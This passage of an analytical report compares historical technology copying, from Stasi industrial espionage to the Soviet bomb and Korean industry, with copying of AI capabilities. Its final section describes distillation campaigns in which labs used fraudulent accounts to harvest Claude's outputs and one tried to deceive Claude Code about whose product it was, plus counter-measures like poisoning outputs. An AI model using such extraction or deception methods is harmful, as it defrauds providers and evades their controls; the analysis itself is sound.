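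The patent result is weaker than the productivity result. If espionage had no effect on patenting, chance would still produce a result this strong about 7% of the time, by the test that best suits a sample of only 16 sectors. The figure for the main productivity result was 1%. In the 2017 version, Glitz and Meyersson also did not use their two instruments to check the patent result, which may instead reflect the Stasi sending more material to sectors where managers already expected research to slow down.

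Two other explanations look less likely. Espionage raised output, which would lower patents per million euros of output even if the number of patents stayed the same, but the estimated effect on productivity would account for a fall of only about 4%. West German patenting in the same sectors did not fall, so it had not simply become harder to invent in those technologies.

Patents may also be a poor guide to what East German engineers were doing. A stolen design is not new, so its copier can't normally patent it. Engineers might have learned a great deal from working out how a Western machine worked without applying for a patent. Glitz and Meyersson report that patent applications closely tracked the number of graduates working in research. This is some evidence that patents reflect research activity, although large sectors would have more of both anyway.

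If espionage did crowd out East German research, the lost research cancelled only about a quarter of the benefit in the 2017 simulations. Without espionage, the overall gap in 1989 would have been about 0.083 log points wider if East German patenting had stayed the same, but only 0.061 wider if patenting had recovered. This estimate is uncertain because the study could not clearly show that East German patents raised productivity at all.

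### Why theft might displace research

The simplest explanation is that stealing looked cheaper than research. At the end of the 1980s, the Stasi's entire foreign intelligence arm had an annual operating budget of about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. The Stasi believed that stolen technology brought in more than 1.5 billion East German marks a year. A planner who trusted those figures would choose to fund more spies over more laboratories. But the budget leaves out what factories and institutes spent making the stolen material work, which was probably far more. The Stasi also estimated that espionage had saved about 75 million marks in research spending, which was small compared with the benefits it claimed.

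Budgets had a similar effect in the Soviet Union, though it bought foreign technology legally as well as stealing it. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010) describes how the high cost of domestic research made it a target for cuts in the early 1960s, just as foreign licences became available.

Managers may also prefer a foreign design because it is known to work, whereas research can fail. Cappiello quotes the economist Joseph Berliner, who thought some Soviet leaders saw borrowed technology as a way to advance quickly without reforming the economy.

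East German companies could send the Stasi lists of the technology they wanted. In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena, a maker of optical and electronic equipment, requested documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. The deliveries that Glitz and Meyersson mention came between May and September 1988, at least 18 months later. If chips doubled in capability every two years, the best chips had become almost 70% more capable by then. Zeiss worked so closely with the Stasi that the Stasi had a branch office on site. Before outsiders knew this, researchers had cited the company as evidence that a socialist firm could innovate.

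Managers also had to show results to their political superiors, who might not ask where they came from. *Out of Sight* (2008), a study of the East German spy Gerhardt Ronneberger, describes talks in 1985 to buy about 50,000 chips from a South Korean manufacturer, which agreed to print an East German company's name on them. The Korean chips cost about half as much as East German ones, but one negotiator blurted out that the main reason for the deal was to save face before the Politburo, the country's ruling committee. *Out of Sight* also concludes that East German industry was largely unable to use the technology that Ronneberger smuggled in.

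According to Glitz and Meyersson, Macrakis puts particular weight on secrecy, arguing that high-tech espionage had to be secret while science needs openness. Scientists who can't say where a design came from can't easily discuss it with colleagues or publish what they learn from it. The secrecy was not total, because the Stasi passed material to research institutes and state companies. Unlike the other mechanisms, secrecy by itself makes stolen material less useful, which lowers *c*. It does the most harm where the state has already cut the research that the stolen material was supposed to replace.

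These mechanisms are all plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly anecdotal. Nobody has shown how much each contributed to the fall in patenting.

### What became of the inventors

East German inventors in fields that had received more stolen information were slightly more likely to keep patenting after 1990, when the spying stopped and they had to compete with West Germans. This suggests that theft had not badly weakened them as researchers. Hünermund and Hipp (2024), in *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall*, followed 25,218 inventors who had been patenting in East Germany in 1989–90. Only 6.7% of them went on to patent in reunified Germany, but one standard deviation more stolen information in an inventor's field raised the chance by 0.6 percentage points.

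Working with stolen Western technology may therefore have taught these people something that West German employers valued. Many went to large companies such as Siemens and Bosch. But the study includes only people who were still inventing at the end of the regime. If espionage led the state to close a laboratory or hire fewer researchers, the people affected would not be in the sample. Theft could therefore have made the remaining researchers more skilled while also reducing their number.

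The skills also moved to different organisations. Glitz and Meyersson suggest that eastern firms lost their main source of know-how in 1990, just as they had to compete with western firms with decades of research experience. They leave open whether relying on espionage contributed to the east's poor economic performance afterwards.

### Was the espionage a success?

Macrakis calls the Stasi's technology theft a failure. She thinks the spies were good at collecting secrets but the economy was bad at using them. In *The Seductions of Snooping* (*Harvard Magazine*, 2008), Gudrais quotes her view that a scientific establishment built on pirated technology "can never be a leader". Glitz and Meyersson, however, say in the 2017 version of their paper that the programme can be viewed as a success.

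Macrakis asks whether East Germany caught up with the West and became a leader in technology, while Glitz and Meyersson ask whether it did better than it would have done without espionage. In electronics, it fell further behind West Germany, but not as far as it would have without espionage. According to the 2017 working paper, West German TFP in that sector was 376% higher than East German TFP in 1972 and 416% higher in 1989, and the 1989 gap would have been 562% without espionage.

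The two sides hardly disagree about the facts. Georgia Tech, where Macrakis taught, reports that she told *Science* the economists had "basically quantified" her findings. In a news article that OODA Loop reposted, Erik Meyersson called espionage "a way to keep up" but not a way to become a world leader.

Macrakis also thinks East Germany would have done better to invest in innovation, though the evidence for this is thinner. Glitz and Meyersson's rough comparison of costs and benefits suggests a very high return on espionage, but it doesn't show what the same money, and the engineers who worked on stolen designs, would have achieved in ordinary research. Which was the better choice probably depends on how long the regime expected to last, since espionage could bring gains within three years, while a research tradition might take decades to do so.

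### What theft does to the originator's research

East German theft had no measurable effect on West German productivity, perhaps because companies in the two countries mostly sold to different customers. Theft does more damage when the thief competes with the victim. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2026) studied 164 publicly known incidents of espionage involving American firms. Most of the incidents benefited China. When the thieves succeeded, the victim's revenue and research spending fell by about 40% within five years. When they failed, neither fell, which suggests the theft itself caused the declines. Publicly known cases may be unusually harmful, so the average theft could do less damage.

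In the catch-up model, less research by the originator lowers *g*, so the frontier moves more slowly. The copier ends up closer to the frontier, but if it does no research of its own, it also improves more slowly in the long run because it has less to copy. Theft could therefore narrow the gap while slowing both sides. Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China's share of export markets grew in the affected industries, and they did not measure research by the firms that received the secrets.

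### Confiscated patents in the United States

Taking foreign technology does not always displace a country's own research. During the First World War, the United States confiscated German-owned American patents and later licensed them to American firms. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) used data on nearly 130,000 chemical inventions and found that patenting by American inventors rose by 20% more in fields where firms received licences than in other fields.

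The terms were very different from East Germany's. According to the Cato Institute's *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, the US government confiscated 4,706 patents and licensed 1,246 of them, mostly between 1919 and 1922. Any genuine American firm or citizen could get a licence by paying a royalty, and no licence was exclusive.

| | East Germany, 1970–89 | United States after 1918 |
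|---|---|---|
| What the copier took | Secret documents and samples | Published patents |
| Who could use it | Organisations the Stasi chose | Any American firm that paid a royalty |
| Supply | New material every year | One fixed batch |
| Patenting by domestic inventors | Probably fell | Rose by 20% |

Competition may explain part of the difference. An American firm that licensed a German invention knew its rivals could license it too, so it had a reason to improve the invention and patent the improvement. An East German state company had no such rivals, and other state companies could usually use its patents.

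The fixed supply of confiscated patents may also have mattered. An American firm that wanted the next German dye could not count on another confiscation, whereas an East German manager could ask for the next chip to be stolen. Patents also leave out much of what a manufacturer needs to know, so the Americans probably had to do research just to make the processes work. Stolen documents leave out a lot too, though, which limits how much of the difference this can explain.

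Both studies compare fields within a country, so neither measures the change in the country's total research. Some American chemists may have moved into the licensed fields from others, in which case the national gain was less than 20%. Some East German researchers may have moved to sectors that received little stolen information, in which case the national loss was smaller than the patent figures suggest.

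The American result is still evidence that copying doesn't always crowd out research. Cheap access to someone else's technology can make research more rewarding when many firms are allowed to build on it and none can rely on getting the next version. East Germany met neither condition, and a state that wants to keep its thefts secret will find it hard to let many firms use what it stole.

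## Do the same factors explain the cases in which copying succeeded?

The evidence for the five factors comes largely from copiers that struggled. If the factors matter, successful copiers should mostly have avoided the same problems. American textile mills, the Soviet atomic bomb and South Korean industry are well-known successes that can be used to test this.

### British machines in American mills

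In the eighteenth century, Britain banned the export of plans and models of its new textile machines and barred craftsmen who knew the machines from emigrating. *The Industrial Revolution in the United States* (Rosenbloom, 2025) reports that the bans largely failed and that most new British technologies were in use abroad within ten years. *Trade Secrets* (Ben-Atar, 2004) describes how American officials and private citizens undermined the bans by encouraging people to smuggle in inventions and artisans, while the United States set new standards for protecting inventions at home.

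The machines were of little use without someone who understood them. Moses Brown of Providence, Rhode Island, had spinning equipment that would not work, according to American Heritage's *Technology Transfer*. Samuel Slater, who had left England listed as a farm labourer, offered to help, and Brown promised him all the profits above interest and depreciation if he could get the equipment working. By 1790 they were partners in a water-powered mill. Local blacksmiths made the metal parts, relying on Slater's knowledge of the critical dimensions and settings, according to Clemson University's *The Spread of the Industrial Revolution*.

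Slater's mills did little that was new, and in 1800 the United States had about 2,000 spindles to Britain's 3.3 million. Larger improvements came after Francis Lowell founded the Boston Manufacturing Company in 1813. Lowell was a Boston merchant who had seen British textile technology while living in Scotland. His company put spinning and weaving in one factory, with water-powered looms. Early power looms kept breaking fine yarn, so Lowell made a single heavy cloth from coarse yarn. This also reduced the need for skilled weavers, who were scarce. The company's sales rose from $24,000 in 1816 to $260,000 in 1820.

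The company had to build its own machines. As the industry grew, machine-makers split off from the mills, and some went on to build locomotives. In 1853 Britain sent industrialists to study American mechanised production, and a parliamentary committee then recommended building a British gun factory on the American model, with American machinery. The copying had compounded by then, although the United States still had only about a sixth as many spindles as Britain.

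### The Soviet atomic bomb

Soviet physicists were good at nuclear physics before the spies sent them anything. Time's *Russian Manhattan Project* reports that a RAND team concluded their papers from 1939 and 1940 were as advanced as any country's. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says that Yakov Zeldovich and Yuli Khariton calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. They based the calculation on a paper that a physicist in Britain had openly published.

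The spy Klaus Fuchs described the American bomb and also warned that plutonium fissions spontaneously, a problem Soviet physicists could not have discovered because they had no plutonium to test.

Estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet bomb programme range from about 18 months to three years. The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, in *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), put it at 18 months or more. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article on Holloway's history of the programme, says that without espionage the Soviets could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952, two or three years after their test in August 1949. American forecasts from before the test don't help much. The CIA predicted in 1946 that the bomb would come between 1950 and 1953, but it had very little evidence. The physicist Arthur Compton said in 1948 that he wouldn't be surprised if it took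 until 1970, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*.

Some of the delay came from a shortage of uranium rather than a lack of technical knowledge. In August 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get enough. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, thought that 100 tons of uranium oxide found in Germany had saved a year in building the first reactor. In 1951 the programme involved over 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it.

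Kurchatov couldn't tell most of his colleagues about the espionage. He suggested promising lines of research as if they were his own ideas, and the physicists then did the work themselves. This secrecy may have protected Soviet research, because physicists who didn't know there was an answer to copy had to find it. East German managers, by contrast, could order more technology to be stolen.

The hydrogen bomb is evidence of what the Soviet physicists could do without a stolen design. Fuchs passed on some American ideas for one in 1948, but the Soviet leadership set up two groups and gave the stolen material to only one of them. Andrei Sakharov, who was in the other group, came up with the first design the Soviets tested, in 1953. In November 1955 they tested a much more powerful design that worked like the American one. The Soviet scientists had just told the party leadership that they didn't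 know whether the Americans had had the same idea, and Holloway takes this as evidence that the Soviets found it themselves. They were three years behind the Americans with this bomb, compared with four years for the atomic bomb.

### South Korea's move from imitation to innovation

Kim (2003), in *Technology Transfer & Intellectual Property Rights*, divides South Korea's development into two stages. In the 1960s and 1970s its firms made plain copies of mature foreign products. In the 1980s and 1990s they increasingly made versions with new features, which took research.

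Old technology was easy to get. Korea did little to enforce patents, and foreign owners rarely objected to copies of products that no longer gave them an advantage. A small repair shop called Wonil built its first rolling mill after studying an imported one.

For more complicated technology, Korean firms paid for licences and complete plants and learned from the suppliers. After a Japanese-led start, the steelmaker Posco expanded three times by 1981, with Korean engineers increasingly in charge, and its foreign engineering costs fell from $6.13 to $0.30 per ton of capacity. Korea also recruited Korean experts back from abroad. In 1967, nearly 97% of foreign-educated Korean scientists lived overseas. In the 1970s the government began offering them very good terms to return, and companies did the same in the 1980s.

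Foreign firms sometimes refused to sell their technology. When a Japanese company would not license its process for making polyester film, a Korean firm and the government's research institute, KIST, worked out how to make the film themselves. The Japanese company then offered a licence. Research therefore gave Korean firms bargaining power as well as knowledge. They needed that power more as they improved. *From Adoption to Innovation* (Choi and Shim, 2024) uses Korean contracts to show that firms closer to their foreign suppliers' productivity paid higher fees and gained less.

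Kim also compares two Korean carmakers. Hyundai bought licences from several foreign firms and had to combine the technologies itself, at its own risk. Daewoo was a joint venture with General Motors and left most of the technology to its partner. Between 1976 and 1981, Daewoo invested only 19% as much as Hyundai in improving its products and processes, though it had about 70% of Hyundai's capacity. In 1982 Hyundai made 8.55 cars per worker and Daewoo made 2.61. Daewoo began to improve within a year of taking over management from General Motors in 1983. Demand and management also differed between the two firms, so the comparison is only suggestive.

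Between 1971 and 2000, Korean research spending rose from 0.32% to 2.68% of GDP. Korea received five American patents in 1969 and 3,679 in 1999. By 1998 Samsung was the world's largest maker of DRAM, a common type of memory chip, according to *Institutions and knowledge* (2018).

### How the cases compare

The table scores these three cases and the earlier ones on the five factors. A question mark shows a doubtful score.

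| Case | Speed of frontier | Copier's skill at the start | How it got the unwritten skill | Tied to the original's design | Own research displaced | Compounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American textiles | Moderate | Moderate? | Hired British mechanics | No | No | Yes |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Fast? | High | Mostly rediscovered it | No | No | Yes? |
| South Korea | Slow, later fast | Low | Suppliers and returning experts | Varied? | No | Yes |
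| Chinese steel plants with training | Moderate | Low | Soviet teachers | No | No | Yes |
| Chinese steel plants with machinery only | Moderate | Low | Mostly did not | No | Little to displace | No |
| Pakistan's centrifuges | Slow | Moderate | A. Q. Khan | No | Unknown | Yes? |
| Iran's centrifuges | Slow | Moderate | Rediscovered it slowly | No | Unknown | Yes |
| Libya's centrifuges | Slow | Low | Did not | No | Little to displace | No? |
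| Soviet mainframes | Fast | Moderate? | Rediscovered part of it | Yes | Partly? | Partly |
| East Germany | Fast | Varied by sector | Rediscovered part of it | In computers | Probably? | No? |

American mechanics are rated "moderate" because they could build simple spinning machines. A craftsman in Philadelphia had made one within five years of the British patent. But Brown still needed Slater to get his machines working.

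The frontier in nuclear weapons moved fast by one measure: explosive power grew several hundredfold between 1945 and 1952. This did little harm to the Soviet Union as a copier, because a 1945 bomb could still destroy a city in 1949. But it is unclear whether the copying compounded. Soviet weapons kept improving, but the physicists who improved them were already excellent and might have done just as well with a later start. The theft may have saved them a few years without making their own research any faster.

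Lock-in varied among Korean firms, as Hyundai and Daewoo show. Pakistan moved on to better centrifuges, but the designs Khan took may have contributed as much to them as Pakistani research did. Libya gave up after six years, but Iran had nothing working at the same stage either.

The Soviet mainframe builders were good at designing computers and bad at making the components, so "moderate" averages a strong skill and a weak one. They gave up designing their own general-purpose computers, but other Soviet computer research continued. In East Germany, the evidence that spying reduced patenting is fairly weak, and some inventors may have learned something lasting.

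### Which factors separate successes from failures?

Skill is the factor that best separates the copiers that succeeded from those that failed. Every copier whose technology compounded either found people who could teach it or was able to rediscover what it was missing. Libya and the steel plants without training did neither. A copier can acquire the skill while copying, as South Korea and the trained steel plants did after starting with little.

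But skilled engineers aren't enough. East Germany and the Soviet mainframe builders had them and still did badly. Both faced a fast-moving frontier, were tied to a foreign design to some extent, and probably gave up some research. Because these factors occur together, we can't tell which of them held the two back. The cases also overlap, since East Germany built computers for the same Soviet-bloc programme, and they shared an economic system.

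It is also hard to separate the copier's own skill from access to unwritten knowledge. Slater brought both to Brown, and the engineers who returned to Korea brought both with them.

A slow frontier seems to give a copier more time without making it succeed. Iran used the time and Libya didn't.

South Korea fits the factors worst. In the 1960s it had little skill and depended on foreign suppliers, yet it came to lead in memory chips, where the frontier moves very fast. The best explanation is that its scores changed. It started with old technologies, which gave it time to learn, and moved to newer ones as its skill grew. That is plausible, but if scores can change along the way, the factors can fit almost any outcome, which makes them harder to test. Anyone scoring the cases also knows how each one ended, and may be tempted to find skill where there was success. The Soviet physicists are a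 useful exception because their skill can be judged from surviving papers they wrote before the theft.

### Other explanations

Competition and exports might explain the successes better than the five factors do. Korean firms had to sell abroad, while East German firms could mostly sell to customers who had no alternative. In *Industrialization and the Big Push*, Choi and Shim (2026) found that Korean firms did better after adopting foreign technology, and that nearby firms benefited too. In the model in the paper's 2024 version, Korea's adoption subsidies have a larger effect when firms can sell to a larger market.

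But the American mills grew up behind trade barriers, and the Soviet bomb had no market. Perhaps it matters more that the people doing the copying suffer if it fails. Hyundai stood to lose its own money. Soviet physicists told a story that Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran their programme, had drawn up a list of who would be shot or imprisoned if the first test failed. Holloway doubts that the list existed but thinks the story shows how the physicists saw their position. Soviet computer factories, by contrast, could meet their quotas even if their machines worked badly.

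Being cut off from foreign suppliers can push copiers to do their own work, and it seems to help those that already have some skill. In December 1807 the United States banned trade with Britain and France. By 1814 the price of cloth relative to raw cotton had nearly doubled, and many new mills had opened. Rosenbloom regards this interruption of trade as one of several lucky accidents without which American industry might not have developed as it did. After the war, Lowell lobbied successfully for a tariff that protected his kind of cloth. In Korea, refused licences had a similar effect on a smaller scale. But when China's steel plants lost their foreign suppliers, only those that had received training did much better than plants that had received nothing.

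A copier may also lack a resource it can't copy. American ironmakers knew about Britain's coal-based methods but kept using older ones into the 1830s because they didn't have suitable cheap coal. Even after they switched, they couldn't compete with British iron until the 1890s. American textile mills successfully copied British technology in the same decades, so a general lack of skill is unlikely to be the whole reason. None of the five factors covers a missing resource, and Soviet uranium is another example.

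Total research spending is a weaker explanation. Korea spent far more on research as it advanced, and the Soviet bomb programme was enormously expensive. But the American mills spent almost nothing on research, and the Soviet mainframe programme cost a great deal and achieved much less than the bomb programme. Korea's spending was also partly a result of its success, since richer firms can afford more research.

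Finally, people may forget that a successful copier ever copied. The United States now defends intellectual property, and countries that it accuses of copying reply that it once did the same, as Ben-Atar says in BackStory's *Segment from Patent Pending*. Many Soviet bomb scientists didn't know until around the end of the Soviet Union how much of their work had started from intelligence. If people forget that these successes began with copying, copying will look less productive than it was. People can also give copying too much credit. *The Spies Who Launched America's Industrial Revolution* (Klein 2019) quotes Ben-Atar's claim that the United States became the world's industrial leader "by illicitly appropriating" European innovations. That claim leaves out Lowell's changes and the American machine-makers.

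### When one threshold is enough

The Soviet Union got much of what it wanted from the bomb without matching the American arsenal. For most of the 1950s it had perhaps a tenth as many nuclear weapons as the United States, but its first test, in 1949, had already ended the American monopoly. According to Holloway, that monopoly was what Stalin had feared most.

If a copier only needs to cross a threshold, stealing a design helps by getting it there sooner. The Soviet Union would have built a bomb anyway, so theft probably saved it two or three years. A state that could never have crossed the threshold without help would gain far more, but it is also the least likely to make the stolen design work.

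The originator can respond by raising the threshold. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet test helped prompt NSC 68, a 1950 American policy paper that called for a huge increase in military spending. The Soviets had kept their programme secret partly to avoid provoking such a buildup. Holloway describes a later study at the Russian weapons laboratory, which concluded that the United States could not have won a war in 1953 with its roughly 1,000 atomic bombs, but that by 1957, with about 5,000 weapons, including hydrogen bombs, it could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet leaders decided that they had to match the American numbers after all. Holloway writes that they had no military need to, but thought the Americans would not otherwise treat them as equals.

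## What has happened so far when AI capabilities were copied?

As of December 2026, there is no publicly known theft of a leading AI model's weights. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) told a US commission in April that China was acquiring American AI through methods that included recruiting researchers, smuggling chips and training on the outputs of American models, but reported no stolen weights.

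A well-hidden theft might not have come to light yet. But Lohn, who leads research on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, gives reasons why China may not have tried very hard. Chinese companies mostly compete to have their models widely used, and a cheap model that is good enough will do for that. The best American models have only recently started to offer a real advantage in hacking. Anthropic withheld one of these, Mythos, from the general public in spring 2026, so a state that wanted to test it would have had to steal it.

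The nearest available evidence comes from thefts of other AI secrets, from distillation, and from models whose makers give the weights away.

### Stolen secrets with no known result

In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took what Toner classifies as algorithmic secrets. There is no public evidence showing whether a rival used them.

In January 2026, a US court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing trade secrets under the Economic Espionage Act. It was the first conviction under that law in a case about AI. Ding worked at Google in 2022 and 2023 and took a great deal of confidential information, much of it about TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs for itself. No chip or model is publicly known to have come from the theft, and a chip design would have been hard to use anyway without a leading-edge factory.

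In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies leading American AI companies with training data. Toner thinks much of it could probably help train advanced models. This may be the easiest of the three hauls to use, since a lab that already trains models could add the data to its own.

Nobody has publicly traced what the recipients did next, so these cases can't show whether the copying compounded. Lohn expects such thefts to become more useful. Someone who steals the design of an advanced chipmaking machine still lacks the engineers who know how to keep it running. But companies are now putting more of what their staff know into files for AI systems to use, and thieves can copy those files.

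### Distillation campaigns

There is much more evidence about distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, and having Claude grade answers |
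| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, and the use of tools and computers |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, and the use of tools |

In some requests, DeepSeek gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write out the reasoning behind them step by step, which produced worked solutions to train on. It also had Claude grade answers. A lab can use such grades in *reinforcement learning*, where a model learns by trial and error from a score for each attempt.

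Copying of this kind can be extremely fast. Carl Zeiss Jena waited at least 18 months for the memory chip it had asked the Stasi to get, but when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The speed is impressive, but it also looks like a sign that MiniMax depended on Anthropic's models.

People disagree about how much Chinese companies gained from distillation. Anthropic thinks their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese companies and calls distillation the "critical core" of their model development. Toner told the Senate that distillation surely helps but is unlikely to be the main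 reason Chinese companies keep up. Toner thinks several other factors matter at least as much, including genuine innovation by Chinese researchers.

Toner's view seems better supported. The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the campaigns' scale and sophistication, but these mainly show how much the companies wanted the data. The Stasi also collected on a huge scale, and most of what it got had little value. The agencies also list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, though OpenAI released GPT-5 more than six months after R1. Perhaps they mean later versions of R1 and V3. Anthropic knows more than anyone about what happened on its own service, but it wants to protect its product and uses the campaigns to argue for export controls.

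According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, the gain from a distillation campaign is hard to measure from outside and probably depends on how well the lab can use the data in its own training. That would again be a matter of absorptive capacity. Chinese labs have also had other help. In February 2026, a senior US official said DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled American chips, Just Security reports.

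Moonshot's Kimi K3 gives a rough idea of the limits of copying. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. Moonshot released K3 in July. Raschka (2026) calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that K3 then matched a score a publicly available American model had first reached 95 days earlier, before Fable 5 came out. So K3 was still behind the model it had learned from.

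AI developers have started to corrupt the outputs that distillers train on. Lohn notes that leaked Anthropic code included a routine for poisoning models built to copy the company's product. The three agencies advise AI companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. The CIA similarly tampered with the American chips that reached Zelenograd.

### Keeping up with a tenth of the compute

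In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The paper examines how a lab with a tenth of the compute could stay close to the leaders. Such a lab could invent better methods, reproduce the leaders' methods, or train on the leaders' outputs, but each of these closes the gap only if it helps that lab more than the leaders.

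Having little compute pushes a lab to invent methods that use less of it, and DeepSeek has produced several. But testing a new method takes compute, and some methods help more in larger training runs. The richer labs can also pay for the best people. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for lower prices in China. Epoch AI therefore thinks the richer labs are more likely to invent new methods faster.

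Attempts to reproduce other people's methods have been more successful. In 2020 Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew only the outlines of its design got fairly close, scoring 80% on a standard measure against AlphaFold's 90%. In 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Several other labs had their own reasoning models within months, some of them using several times less compute.

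But even if a lab understood a new method immediately, it might need three months to train a model that used it, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. The richer labs also copy from the poorer ones, which is easy when the poorer ones publish their work.

MiniMax and Zhipu both spend much more on compute for experiments than for final training runs. If copying were enough, they could skip most of those experiments. Their spending is evidence against the simplest kind of crowding out, in which a copier stops doing research because it can copy. Copying could still have reduced their research somewhat, since nobody knows how much they would have spent on experiments if they couldn't distill. Some of the experiments may also help them copy, by showing which of the leaders' methods work and how, as Cohen and Levinthal would have expected. Unlike East German state companies, MiniMax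 and Zhipu have rivals with access to the same originals, so neither can get ahead by copying alone.

Epoch AI finds distillation the most promising of the three approaches. Its main example comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 to train Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models. In a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, the trained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored 72.6%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Much of the skill therefore carries over, but less of it fits into a very small model.

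This took only about 4 billion tokens (fragments of text). Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, it would have collected about 1.5 billion, which isn't negligible.

How much compute distillation saves depends on what the lab wants. To reach a given score on one mathematics test, the distilled Qwen models needed a hundredth or less of the compute for *pre-training*, the first and usually largest stage of training. On a science test, the saving was only several-fold. Epoch AI guesses that the saving is also several-fold across a broad range of skills, though it calls the evidence "shoddy". Distilled models may do better on well-known tests than in ordinary use. Originators can also limit copying by keeping their strongest models to themselves. A lab that wants broad reasoning skills will probably still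 have to do a lot of its own reinforcement learning.

A several-fold saving from distillation doesn't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, so a lab that distills should end up closer to the frontier than its compute would suggest, but still behind. In the catch-up model, such a lab is a copier with a higher *c*, the rate at which it learns from the originator. Epoch AI doesn't expect the gap between American and Chinese labs to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building enormous data centres while export controls hold Chinese companies back. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap may be widening.

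### How many months behind?

Many Chinese labs publish their models' weights, so anyone can compare these "open-weight" models with earlier American ones. Recent estimates of how far they lag behind American models range from about three to seven months.

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka calculated that a publicly available proprietary model had first reached its score on a general index 93 days earlier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer lag on an index of cybersecurity skills, where the best open-weight model was Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

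Part of the difference is timing, because a lag measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, after Barry's estimate. GLM-5.3 dates from August, according to the timeline in *Open Language Models* (Lambert 2026). It had been out for about two months when Barry measured the lag, so it was probably four or five months behind when it was new.

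That still leaves a difference of two or three months, which may come from the skills measured. American companies restrict access to their models that are best at hacking, so these should be harder to distill than models for ordinary coding. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that comparing models from different years on a single set of tests is a mistake, because every test belongs to a particular era. Secrecy adds more uncertainty, since, as Raschka points out, labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Security expert Alex Stamos similarly told Axios, in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, that Chinese labs may well have very good models that they haven't released.

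A lag of a few months can be a large gap when the frontier moves this fast. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind closed models in the length of task they can complete. In that time, the tasks that closed models can handle become 1.74 times as long. By the same estimates, this length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, but that projection is unreliable because copiers tend to slow down as they get closer.

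For some purposes the lag hardly matters. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 worked out how to hack six versions of the Firefox browser by studying security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. Each hack cost about $1,000.

### What people have built from open weights

Downloading open weights is legal and gives someone roughly what a thief would get by stealing a model's weights. The download usually leaves out much of what went into making the model. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data. If having the weights were enough to start a research tradition, some of the people who downloaded them should have started one.

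Most users just run the model or adapt it to a job. According to Lohn, even major American companies use Chinese models, because they can run them on their own servers without sending sensitive data to an American AI company. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. These users gain a useful capability, but they would have to wait for DeepSeek or somebody else to design the next model.

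DeepSeek's work with Qwen2.5 is the clearest case of a lab making another lab's weights much stronger. But the improvement came from R1, a better model that DeepSeek had already developed, so a lab with only the Qwen weights couldn't have done the same. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have each released a series of improved models, but these are their own models. There is no well-documented case of a lab building a series of ever better models from another lab's weights.

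This is weaker evidence against compounding than it looks. Most labs that could build a successor already have models about as good as any they could download, so they have little reason to start from someone else's. A lab that stole a frontier model's weights would have a better model than its own, and so a much stronger reason to build on it.

Most of these models could also do very little research. Cloutier and colleagues write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that customers pay Anthropic for, but both models date from the summer of 2026. Even a very capable lab might not have built and released a successor with them by December.

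MiniMax may come closest to showing what a copier would do with AI that can do research. The three US agencies say that it trained on Claude's outputs and also used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to write and improve its own software. It tried to trick Claude Code into believing that it was a MiniMax product. MiniMax was in effect using Anthropic's AI as an engineer, and Anthropic could stop this by finding and closing the accounts it used, which wouldn't have worked if MiniMax had had the model's weights.

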